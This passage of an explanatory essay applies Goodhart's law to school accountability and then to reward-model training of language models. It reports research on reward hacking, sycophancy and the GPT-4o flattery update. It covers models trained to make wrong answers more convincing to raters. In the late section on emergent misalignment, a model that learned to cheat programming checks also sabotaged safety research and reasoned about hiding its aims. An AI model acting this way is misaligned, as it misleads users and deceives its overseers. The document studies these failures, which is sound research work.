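South Carolina gave schools much less room to exclude pupils. It allowed exemptions only in line with federal guidelines, and its ratings also counted graduation and how many pupils qualified for scholarships. *School accountability yields long-term gains for students* (Danelski, 2025) describes a study of more than 54,000 pupils that compared high schools just below the cutoff for the lowest rating with those just above it. Pupils at the schools just below the cutoff were nearly 3 percentage points less likely to be arrested as adults, a fall of 12%. The schools achieved this with little extra spending and few changes of staff. In an earlier draft of the study, Eren, Figlio and colleagues (2023) found little sign that schools had gamed the system, and no significant effect on pupils at the top end of the ratings.

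These results support the explanation for what happened in Texas, since pressure helped pupils where schools had no easy way to evade it. They are not conclusive. The 2023 draft also found that fewer pupils relied on welfare as adults, but the final version found no significant effect. Choi objects more generally to this type of comparison because pupils spend four years in high school and the school's rating may change after the first.

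*The Long-Run Effects of Consequential School Accountability* (Mansfield and Slichter, 2026) estimates the effect of having a school accountability system at all, across the whole United States. States introduced accountability at different times, so people born a few years apart in the same state had different amounts of exposure to it. A typical system with tests in seven grades added about 0.1 years of education. Incomes rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant in most versions of the analysis.

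They also looked for the damage that critics of teaching to the test expect. If schools had given up creativity for arithmetic and reading, their former pupils should have ended up in jobs that use more maths and literacy and less creativity. In an earlier version of the paper, Mansfield and Slichter (2021) found that each year of exposure changed the use of any of these skills by at most a few thousandths of a standard deviation. Occupation is a rough guide to a person's skills, and a national average could easily hide a small group that lost a lot, such as the low scorers in Texas. But large and widespread harm would probably have shown up in these results.

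Rewarding teachers for results has also worked better outside Kenya. Mansfield and Slichter describe an Israeli programme in very low-performing schools that raised pupils' earnings at ages 28 to 30 by an estimated 8% to 9%, although the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. Cohodes, Eren and Ozturk, in *The Long Run Effects of a Comprehensive Teacher Performance Pay Program*, found that a scheme for high-need schools in a southern US state led pupils to get more education, commit less crime and depend less on government assistance.

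Americans are now arguing about whether schools need more of this pressure. Congress replaced No Child Left Behind with a weaker law in 2015, and achievement has fallen over the past decade. *The U.S. Is in a 'Learning Recession.' Is NCLB's End to Blame?* (Schwartz, 2026) covers a Stanford report that attributes part of the decline to the change in federal policy. If the report is right, the pressure did more for learning than its critics thought. A year earlier, Chalkbeat had found relatively little research on this point. It also quoted Jennifer Jennings, one of the researchers on the Texas study, who doubts that schools could repeat the earlier gains, because those came from moving from very little accountability to a lot.

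### A score as a credential

So far the goal has been learning, or what learning leads to. A pupil may also want a high score because it gets her into a school or a job. In Kenya, the exam at the end of primary school determines whether a pupil can attend secondary school, and which one. Glewwe and colleagues point out that learning exam technique probably raises her chance of a place but doesn't directly make her more productive. If the number of places is fixed, raising her chance lowers other pupils' chances.

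Suppose that 200 pupils compete for 100 places, and the pupil ranked 101st spends ten hours on exam technique and moves up to 100th. She gets a place and another pupil loses one. If all 200 then spend ten hours on technique and benefit equally, the original 100 get the places and everyone has lost ten hours, or some learning if the hours came out of lessons. No pupil can safely stop, because she would fall behind the others. Raising scores is causal Goodhart for the group as a whole but not for each pupil, because her own score does affect whether she gets a place.

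Pupils from richer families in Kenya already had practice exams and coaching, and Glewwe and colleagues suggest that the prizes may have given poorer pupils the same chance to prepare. That would make access to secondary school fairer even if nobody learned anything from the extra sessions.

A credential that doesn't reflect learning can leave its holder worse off. In the Texas schools trying to reach the higher rating, low scorers were if anything slightly more likely to finish high school, because more of them received special education diplomas, which did not require passing the exam, but they went on to earn less. The lenient grading that Denning and colleagues studied seems to have a similar effect, since pupils got higher marks but their estimated lifetime earnings still fell.

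## Does training on a learned reward select good answers or manufacture high scores?

Training on a learned reward can raise a language model's score in different ways, just as Texas schools could raise a pass rate by teaching their weakest pupils or by excluding them from the count. Training can make the good answers the model sometimes gives more frequent, which resembles selection. It can also teach the model to change every answer by adding something that scores well, which is an intervention.

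### How training from human feedback works

Developers first train a language model on a large body of text, and usually also on examples of good answers. The resulting starting model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt and writes by drawing from that distribution. Training from human feedback then changes the distribution in stages, which Gans (2026) describes for economists in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*.

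1. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer.
2. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted choice. In the usual formula, an answer that scores 1 point more than its rival should win 73% of the time.
3. The policy, which begins as a copy of the starting model, writes answers, and the reward model scores them. An algorithm, often one called PPO, then adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The policy writes new answers and the cycle repeats.
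4. A penalty discourages the policy from moving too far from the starting model.

The policy therefore maximizes

average score − β × KL divergence from the starting model

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the KL divergence, take the logarithm of how many times more likely the policy makes each answer than the starting model did, and average this over the policy's answers. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why developers need the penalty. Without it, the best policy would give only the highest-scoring answer, every time. This would happen even if the scores were perfect.

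Best-of-n sampling is a simpler method that leaves the model unchanged. It draws n answers from the starting model, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. OpenAI found that this could compete with reinforcement learning. For WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web, picking the highest-scoring of 64 answers worked better than training on the reward. But best-of-n cannot move far from the starting model, because its KL divergence from that model is only log n − (n − 1)/n. Reaching a divergence of 10 takes about 60,000 answers to each prompt.

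### Why length earns credit

A reward model is trained only to predict which answer people will prefer, so it rewards any feature that helps with the prediction. Suppose answer quality has mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward model cannot observe it directly. The model receives two cues, content and length, each equal to quality plus independent noise of variance 1. Better answers tend to be longer, but adding words does not make an answer better.

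The two cues are equally reliable, so the best linear score gives them equal weight. Their average has noise of variance ½, so only 1/(1 + ½), or two thirds, of any difference in the average reflects quality. The score is therefore two thirds of the average:

score = (content + length) / 3

Length gets as much weight as content, although it does nothing for quality.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, deliberately produced this effect. They put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the preferred answers in a training set and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test set, the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers. A standard reward model trained on the altered data identified the preferred answer 59% of the time, compared with 71% without the planted phrase.

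The training data also determine whether longer answers get higher or lower scores. On maths problems, the standard reward models that Yang and colleagues tested gave longer solutions lower scores.

Comparing the scores of long and short answers overstates how much padding would raise a score. In the example above, answers that are one unit longer score half a point more on average, but adding one unit to a given answer raises its score by only a third of a point. The rest of the difference is because longer answers also tend to have better content.

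In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) measured how changing an answer affects the score real reward models give it. They had a language model rewrite each answer to change only its length, then rewrite the result to change the length back. Rewriting also corrects typos and tidies the prose, so they compared the first rewrite with the second instead of with the original. Length had a much smaller effect than simple comparisons suggested, and the researchers think much of the reported "length bias" may come from those comparisons. However, even a small effect can matter in training if padding is easy to learn. They say it is unclear how a reward model's sensitivity carries over to the model trained on it.

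### Three ways to gain a point

Padding an answer by 3 units raises its score by 1 but leaves its quality unchanged. If the answers themselves stay the same but high-scoring ones become more frequent until the average score rises by 1, average quality also rises by 1. This is because the score is the best estimate of quality, so answers that score a point higher are on average a point better.

A third possibility is that the model learns to write better answers. Quality raises both cues, so making every answer 1.5 units better adds 1.5 to both content and length, which also raises the score by 1. The table compares the three possibilities, assuming normal distributions.

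| How the average score rises by 1 | Quality | Content | Length | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-scoring answers become more frequent | +1 | +1.5 | +1.5 | 0.75 |
| Every answer gets padding | 0 | 0 | +3 | 4.5 |
| Every answer gets better | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 | 1.13 |

Reweighting gains less quality than real improvement because it also favours answers whose cues overstate their quality. It makes the average answer longer without lengthening any individual answer, so a rise in length after training does not prove that the model is padding its answers.

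Padding in this example is a lost opportunity by the two baselines, since it leaves quality where it started. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats a rising score with falling quality as the characteristic sign of overoptimization, but notes that an exploit can also leave quality unchanged.

### The ideal result is a reweighting

Korbak and colleagues show that the policy that best satisfies the penalized objective has a simple form. For each answer,

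new probability = starting probability × exp(score / β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, setting β to ⅔ produces the first row of the table. If one answer scores a point more than another, the ratio of their probabilities grows by a factor of about 4.5.

This factor depends only on an answer's score. If a tenth of the starting model's answers that score 2 are mostly padding, a tenth of the ideal policy's answers with that score will be too. High scores become more common, but a given score is as reliable a sign of quality as before. The policy writes new answers, but their distribution is the same as if someone had selected them from the starting model's output.

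Best-of-n also chooses by score alone, so by Garrabrant's test, causal Goodhart cannot occur with either best-of-n or the ideal policy. In the example, keeping the best of six answers raises both average score and average quality by about 1.03. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes Best-of-Poisson, a variant that draws a varying number of answers and almost matches the ideal trade-off between score and KL divergence.

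Training on a learned reward can do harm. Gans gives an example with three possible answers to a prompt. Two have starting probabilities of 49% each and are acceptable with probability 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a starting probability of 2% and is acceptable with probability only 0.4, but a spurious feature gives it the highest score.

| Answer | Starting probability | Acceptability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
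| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The starting model's average acceptability is 0.743. As β falls, the ideal policy first shifts probability from the second answer to the first, and the average rises to about 0.86. Probability then shifts to the third answer. The average drops below its starting value once β is below about 0.008, and eventually approaches 0.4. Best-of-n does active harm from n = 19 onward. At n = 19, the third answer is among the candidates, and wins, about 32% of the time, which pulls the average below 0.743. The answers themselves have not changed, so this is extremal rather than causal Goodhart.

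Selection can also fail because it works on each prompt separately, while the reward model learns from all prompts together. Suppose some users ask for a brief reply, so for them length equals noise minus quality. When the reward model adds content and length, quality cancels out and the score is pure noise, so selecting on it doesn't improve the replies those users get.

### What real training can do instead

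Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways training can go wrong. The ideal policy may be a bad target, as in Gans's example, or training may fail to reach that policy. Causal Goodhart can occur only in the second case.

A perfect optimizer would gain little from padding. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) proves that a policy falls short of the best possible value of the objective by β times its KL divergence from the ideal policy. In the example, with β = ⅔, the ideal policy has an objective value of 0.5 and an untrained policy has a value of 0. Padding every answer by 3 units gives −2, because the starting model rarely writes answers so much longer than their quality would predict. A policy that could only pad would do best by adding half a unit, which would raise the objective by only about 0.08.

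However, real training does not calculate the ideal probabilities. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning theory textbook, describes PPO as one approximate way of optimizing the objective. PPO adjusts a single network that produces all the policy's answers, so if long answers score well in one batch, the adjustment may lengthen answers everywhere, including good ones that needed nothing added. The next batch comes from the adjusted policy, so once-rare lengths become normal, and training can push them further. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), warns that this loop makes reward hacking and drift from the original distribution central concerns.

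There is good evidence that trained policies can end up far from the ideal policy, which reaches any given average score with the smallest possible KL divergence. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, so the trained policies must have changed in ways that the score did not require. These changes were not necessarily padding, since a policy can change in ways that affect neither score nor quality. Most of the runs also had no explicit KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the policy achieved a higher score for the same divergence but did no better on their measure of true quality, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) takes the higher score as evidence that the penalty leads to a different policy.

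Training that changes answers can also do better than selection, because it can teach the model to write better answers. Suppose training can adjust the quality of all answers and the amount of padding, and that a unit of quality adds ⅔ to the score while a unit of padding adds ⅓. A gradient step changes each in proportion to its effect on the score, so if both are equally easy to change, it adds two units of quality for each unit of padding. Quality then rises by 1.2 for every point of score, compared with 1 for selection. If padding is ten times as easy to change, quality rises by only 0.43 per point. Training does worse than selection once padding accounts for more than a third of the gain in score.

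Researchers do not know how much of the gain usually comes from new ability. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) describes one hypothesis, that reinforcement learning mostly concentrates probability on answers the starting model already made likely. If so, its benefits resemble those of selection and will level off at a limit set by the starting model. Padding has no such limit, because adding another paragraph requires no new ability.

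### Is length a case of causal Goodhart?

Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example of causal Goodhart. They regard causal Goodhart as a generalization of regressional Goodhart, with random noise as a special case, and expect the two to look alike in their experiments. Whether they are right depends on how the answers get longer.

If a developer only selects among answers, using length as a proxy leads to regressional Goodhart, not causal Goodhart. In the calculation above, choosing answers that are 3 units longer on average raises quality, but only by 1.5.

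If training pads answers, that is an example of causal Goodhart. Gao and colleagues' prediction about how it would appear holds as long as the padding is harmless and accounts for a constant share of the gain in score. Quality then rises in a straight line, but more slowly than it otherwise would, as their formula for regressional Goodhart also predicts. If padding accounts for more of the gain as real improvements run out, quality levels off instead. If readers dislike the padding, quality can fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the falls in their own results mainly to extremal Goodhart, but harmful padding could produce a similar curve.

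Their experiment could also have missed some padding. To avoid the cost of human judges, they used a larger reward model as the measure of true quality and trained the smaller ones on its choices. If the larger model scored answers higher for being longer, padding would have counted as an improvement.

The distinction affects whether new human comparisons can help. Gao and colleagues calculate that periodically retraining the reward model would not reduce the regressional part of the loss. But retraining can reduce causal Goodhart. Suppose the policy pads some answers much more than others, which adds 3 to the variance of length. A reward model trained on new comparisons should then cut the weight on length from ⅓ to 1/9. If the policy instead adds the same padding to every answer, the padding cancels out in each comparison and the weight stays at ⅓. Developers would have to include unpadded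 answers in the comparisons to find out that the padding achieved nothing.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* goes further than Gao and colleagues by treating reward hacking in general as a causal failure. In its account, a reward model learns from observed preferences, and the policy then manipulates surface features that do not affect what people really want. This explanation fits padding but not Gans's example, where selection alone makes answers worse.

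The causal account suggests removing features such as length from the score. Yang and colleagues do something similar by training the reward model to separate features that cause preferences from those that do not. In the example, a score based on content alone would not reward padding. But it would also make best-of-n about 13% less effective, because length is a useful sign of quality when answers have not been padded. It can therefore make sense to use a feature such as length when selecting answers but remove it from the reward used in training.

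### When the reward is the goal itself

In Ashton's barometer experiment, the dog was rewarded for the goal itself, walking in the right clothes for the weather, and not for a high reading. Going out without a coat after pressing the button therefore brought poor rewards, and A2C could learn from them that pressing it was useless, without needing a causal diagram.

Rewarding the goal does not guarantee this discovery. With the air pressure hidden, DQN received the same kind of reward and still pressed the button in every run. When Ashton let it observe the pressure, it never settled on pressing the button. He also tried a version in which the pressure usually stayed the same from one period to the next, so the current weather helped predict the next period's. With the pressure hidden again, A2C found the best strategy in all ten runs and averaged 3.58 points, while DQN still learned to press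 the button every time and averaged 0.87.

Now suppose the dog instead earned a point for each high reading. Pressing the button would earn a point every time, while waiting would earn one only half the time. Any competent algorithm would learn to press the button. More experience would never reveal the mistake, because the reward would not depend on the weather.

Training on a reward model resembles this second version. Like A2C, PPO trains on the current policy's behaviour, which helps it learn how its actions actually affect the reward. This protected A2C from a useless action, but in the length example it would lead PPO to adopt one, because 3 units of padding reliably add a point.

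Developers can sometimes bring the reward closer to the goal by basing it on whether an answer is correct. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the same penalized objective applies to such rewards. For a maths problem, a program can compare the final answer with the known solution, so a policy gains nothing by padding its response. But if the user also wants a clear explanation, the check covers only part of the goal, and training may still neglect the rest.

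## What has rewarding length, style and agreement done to answers?

Length, tidy formatting and agreement with the user often accompany good answers, so reward models tend to score answers with these features higher. An unnecessary paragraph wastes a few seconds of a reader's time, but an answer that confirms her mistake leaves her believing something false.

### Longer answers

The best-known measurements date from 2023 and concern small models. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used PPO to train a model with 7 billion parameters on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to general questions, Stack uses votes on technical answers, and RLCD contains pairs of replies that a language model wrote when instructed to be more or less helpful. Training lengthened the answers on all three sets, most of all on WebGPT, where the average rose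 from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words).

Singhal and colleagues separated the effect of length from other effects by grouping answers of similar length and comparing scores within each group before and after training. On WebGPT, the average score rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, so about 98% of the gain came from writing more. The share of the gain left after accounting for length was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where the starting answers were already close to the length limit.

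They then replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. The table shows how often language models imitating human raters preferred each method's answers to those of the starting model, with average length in tokens in brackets. 50% means no difference.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
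| Training on length alone | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Picking the longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Training on length alone worked about as well as training on the learned reward. A bias toward long answers in the simulated ratings can explain at most part of this result, because on WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers produced longer text than training on length did but got lower ratings.

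Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty explains why the answers improved. Reaching the target length by repetition would have moved the model far from its starting point and incurred a large penalty, so the model may have learned to write more descriptive answers instead. Without the penalty, the answers on WebGPT and RLCD grew even longer, but the raters preferred them only 53% and 51% of the time. If they are right, the reward for length improved the answers indirectly, much as rewarding open-source contributions can lead job applicants to study more.

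Raters detected no harm from these rewards compared with the starting model, but the rewards did make answers longer than necessary. When Singhal and colleagues rescaled the WebGPT rewards during training, answers averaged 128 tokens instead of 230. Raters preferred the shorter answers 49% of the time, so the extra hundred or so tokens made almost no difference to the raters.

Some newer reward models favour concise answers. *One Bias After Another* (March 2026) tested reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems, with one solution much wordier than the other. An older model chose the correct solution 84% of the time when it was the wordy one, but only 50% of the time when it was concise. Four newer models did better when the correct solution was concise. One of them chose it 85% of the time, compared with 71% when it was wordy. Training on rewards from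 such a model would tend to shorten solutions, and might eventually remove steps that a pupil needs.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a 3-billion-parameter model was trained on a recent reward model without any correction for length. Here too, accuracy on open-ended factual questions stayed at its starting level, about 56%, and the model's expressed confidence didn't change either. Accuracy did fall when a penalty for length was added. Compared with the starting model, training without the penalty was at worst a lost opportunity, although factual accuracy is only part of what makes an answer good.

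The best evidence on models that people use is a benchmark of 304 prompts that need only a very short answer. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) counted how many characters 76 models wrote beyond the shortest sufficient answer. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, answered in one word, while several newer models added the planet's diameter and other facts. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also the least wordy overall, with a typical excess of 23 characters. GPT-5.2 had an excess of 87 and was still among the ten least wordy.

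Newer models were slightly wordier on average, but release date accounted for only about 4% of the variation between models. The benchmark measures padding by comparing each answer with an ideal short one. It doesn't compare the answer with what the same model would have written before training on a reward, so it can't measure how much of the padding the rewards caused.

An extra 87 characters is about 15 words, or roughly four seconds of reading. Borisov and colleagues add the cost of computing and electricity, which is trivial for one answer but can matter across millions. Padding leaves a reader slightly worse off because it takes up her time, but she still gets the facts and can skip the rest. If the goal is a correct and informative answer, harmless padding is a lost opportunity.

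Extra text can also do active harm by introducing errors. Borisov and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chiang and Lee, who gave models questions that already contained their answers. Models trained on human feedback often worked through long calculations anyway and made mistakes, so they were less accurate than they would have been with short, direct answers.

### Formatting and tone

A change of style can improve answers. In *Lecture 9* of his course on training from human feedback, Lambert compares answers from the same models before and after training on preferences. The earlier answers tend to be a solid block of prose. The later ones keep the same facts but begin with a definition and use headings and numbered lists. These changes make the answers easier for readers to use, so this isn't causal Goodhart.

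Training a model for style can also weaken its other skills. Lambert quotes the developers of the Chinese model Qwen, who reported in 2023 that training on preferences improved human ratings but lowered benchmark results. This actively harmed the skills that declined, much as a teacher harms students' discussion skills by neglecting them to teach more arithmetic. But the trade-off is not inevitable, since the same stage of training improved conversation, maths and coding together in the open Tülu 3 models.

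The clearest example of waste comes from changing a prompt rather than training a model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a system that identified defects and explained its reasoning to an automated judge. An automatic revision of the system's instructions copied the judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23% to 80%, but the system was no more precise at finding defects than before. The revision did not damage this part of the work, but it was a wasted attempt at improvement because it changed only the wording.

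Style can also mislead people who rely on rankings. In April 2025, Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick model had placed second on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between answers from two models. According to Lambert, Meta had entered a special version tuned for those voters, with long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. The version it released behaved differently and later placed far lower. This harmed anyone who chose the released model because of the ranking, even though tuning the special version did not make the released model any worse.

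### Agreeing with people who are wrong

Users are often right, so a correct answer often agrees with them. Suppose users are right 80% of the time, and a model that ignores their opinions is right 90% of the time. If training makes the model agree with everyone, its accuracy falls to 80%. The same change would raise a weaker model's accuracy from 70% to 80%. In both cases, the model stops correcting users who are mistaken. Those users bear the entire loss, which is larger the more accurate the model was before the change.

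Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested whether reward models encourage it. They added a user's mistaken belief to each of a set of factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

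They then used best-of-n to select answers by their scores. Selecting from more answers produced more sycophancy on questions where the reward model scored endorsement higher, and less on the others. The harm occurs because the reward model gives wrong answers higher scores on some questions. It comes from selection, so it is not causal Goodhart.

An average over all questions can hide this. Suppose the starting model endorses a user's mistake 20% of the time, and endorsement scores one point higher than correction on 35% of questions and one point lower on the rest. In the earlier example of ideal training, one extra point multiplied an answer's relative probability by about 4.5. Training of that strength would raise endorsement to 53% on the first group and reduce it to 5% on the others. The overall rate would rise only from 20% to 22%, although many users would get much worse answers.

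The effect also depends on how often the starting model endorsed mistakes. If it did so only 1% of the time, the same training would raise the rate to just 4% on the questions where endorsement scored higher. A reward that favours agreement therefore does the most damage on questions where the starting model sometimes agreed and sometimes didn't.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented failure in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. In one conversation that Lambert reproduces, a user claimed to feel like a god and a prophet, and the model responded with admiration. About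 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This counts as displaced effort, because training had been pushing partly towards honest answers and some of that pressure moved to pleasing the user. Lambert's intuition is that reinforcement learning always favors whichever objective is easiest to improve, and it may be easier for a model to become more agreeable than more accurate.

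Users' ratings of their own conversations may be an especially risky proxy. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people who rate answers to their own questions are more likely to reward agreement, because they share the mistaken belief in the question, while an independent rater often would not. They did not test this conjecture, but it would apply to ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which come from the people who wrote the prompts.

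Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks and went ahead. It later called this the wrong decision.

The natural baseline is the previous version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI restored. In OpenAI's own judgement, the update made answers worse than that version's, so it did active harm. OpenAI did not publish an estimate of how many people the update affected or how badly, so the size of the harm is unknown.

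### How much sycophancy comes from preferences?

The GPT-4o episode does not show that training on preferences usually makes models more sycophantic. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models at four stages: after initial training on text, after supervised training on example answers, after training on preferences, and in their final form. One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, and another measured how often it sided with the user's stated opinion. The third checked for socially sycophantic advice, such as validating the user or accepting a doubtful premise. The table gives averages over the three models.

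| Test | Text only | After example answers | After preferences | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Gives socially sycophantic advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the increase in the last two tests came from training on the example answers. Training on preferences raised sycophancy in four of the nine before-and-after comparisons (three models on three tests), by 4.2 percentage points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. The net change over all nine was only about 0.3 points. Training on preferences also made two of the three models less likely to abandon correct answers.

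However, these models learned directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model scoring their new answers. Training on a learned reward may have different effects. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, a model was more sycophantic after PPO training than before. The example answers also may not be an independent cause. OpenAI, for instance, takes some of its examples from existing models, which may pass on tendencies they learned from earlier rewards.

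Automatic checks of correctness do not necessarily prevent sycophancy. Among the three models, the largest increase after training on example answers occurred in OLMo 3's final stage, which rewarded answers a program could verify. OLMo 3 sided with the user's opinion in 82% of cases before that stage and 94% after it.

Current models are still sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested models including those behind the leading chat products in September 2026. Every model gave people more reasons for the choice they were leaning towards than against it, and on average every model flattered them. Sycophancy showed no upward trend over time. These results don't establish how much harm the models do, because someone's initial leaning may be sound.

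Rewards for length and for agreement can also favor different answers. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people who had described a conflict on Reddit and whom other readers had judged at fault. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. Telling people they are wrong usually takes some explanation, so some of what looks like padding may be useful.

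### Wrong answers that sound right

A model can also gain approval by making its mistakes harder to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Raters had three minutes to judge each argument and ten to judge each program, and they earned more when they judged correctly.

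Wen and colleagues trained one model on a reward that imitated people's judgments of such arguments, and another on a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. For programs, the reward was an automatic check that ran only the two easiest tests, to imitate a hurried rater. The table compares each model before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in raters' approval | Raters' error rate | Share of wrong answers that raters accepted |
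|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed, but raters became much worse at recognizing mistakes. With the task-specific reward, they did worse than chance. After training, the reading models presented invented evidence more convincingly and contradicted themselves less often when defending a wrong answer. The programs became harder to read, and faulty ones often passed the simple tests that raters wrote.

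Whether this is waste or harm depends on the goal. If the goal is correct answers, it is a lost opportunity, because the models were about as accurate as before, and accuracy improved when Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead. It is active harm if the goal is for people to know which answers to trust, because they judged the trained models' answers less accurately than the original models' answers.

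However, the reading experiment had a serious flaw. In ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll examined the code and found that it had cut the passages to a small fraction of their length, which made about 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer. The reward models had no access to the passages, so they could assess only whether an argument sounded plausible.

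Fluri, Chandna and Carroll repeated the experiment with the general reward model. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full passages, used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. The shortened passages therefore seem to be the main reason the original training failed to improve accuracy.

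The difference fits the model's incentives for gaming. A model that cannot see the passage has no way to improve its answers, so it can raise its score only by arguing more persuasively. Once it can see the passage, it can also raise its score by finding the right answer. But Fluri and colleagues repeated only one of the three experiments and did not use human raters. They also found that the programming experiment had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Wen and colleagues' results show that optimizing for approval can make mistakes more convincing, but they are weak evidence of how often ordinary training does so.

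### When exploiting a reward changes other behaviour

Training on an exploitable reward can also affect how a model behaves in unrelated tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable. The rewards came from automatic checks of the code, not from a reward model trained on human judgments.

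The model learned to pass the checks without solving the problems, when the same training could have taught it to write better code instead. But at about the time it learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in unrelated tests. When the researchers asked it to help with safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about how to hide its real aims. It also cooperated with people who described harmful intentions.

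This is active harm compared with the same model before it learned to cheat, and it extended well beyond the tasks that the reward covered. After further training on human feedback, the model behaved well in ordinary conversations but still misbehaved when it acted more independently, for example while working on code.

A small change to the training instructions, telling the model that exploiting the checks was acceptable in this setting, reduced its misbehaviour elsewhere by 75% to 90%, even though it still cheated on almost every task. The researchers think that models learn from ordinary text to associate cheating with other bad conduct, and that permission weakens the association. The model earned high scores by cheating both with and without permission, which suggests that the wider harm came from what it learned by earning them dishonestly, rather than from the scores themselves.

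The experiment made cheating unusually easy to learn, because the researchers supplied information about the exploits and chose vulnerable tasks. It also doesn't show that padding or flattery would spread the same way, since a model can learn to write long answers without breaking any rule. Anthropic still took the risk seriously enough to start using the altered instructions when training its Claude models.

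## Does more training leave the model worse than when it started?

Suppose careful judges give a model's answers an average score of 50 out of 100. Training on a reward raises the average to 70, and further training lowers it again. If the average ends at 60, the model has lost half of its gains but is still better than when it started, so the extra training is a lost opportunity compared with stopping at 70. If the average ends at 40, training has done active harm. Researchers call both cases overoptimization, so a report of overoptimization doesn't by itself show which one occurred.

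### The 2022 experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton traced such curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. In place of human judges, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained the proxies, smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these choices. They then optimized a GPT-3 family language model against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score. They set the starting model's average gold score to 0, so a negative average means active harm by the gold model's standard.

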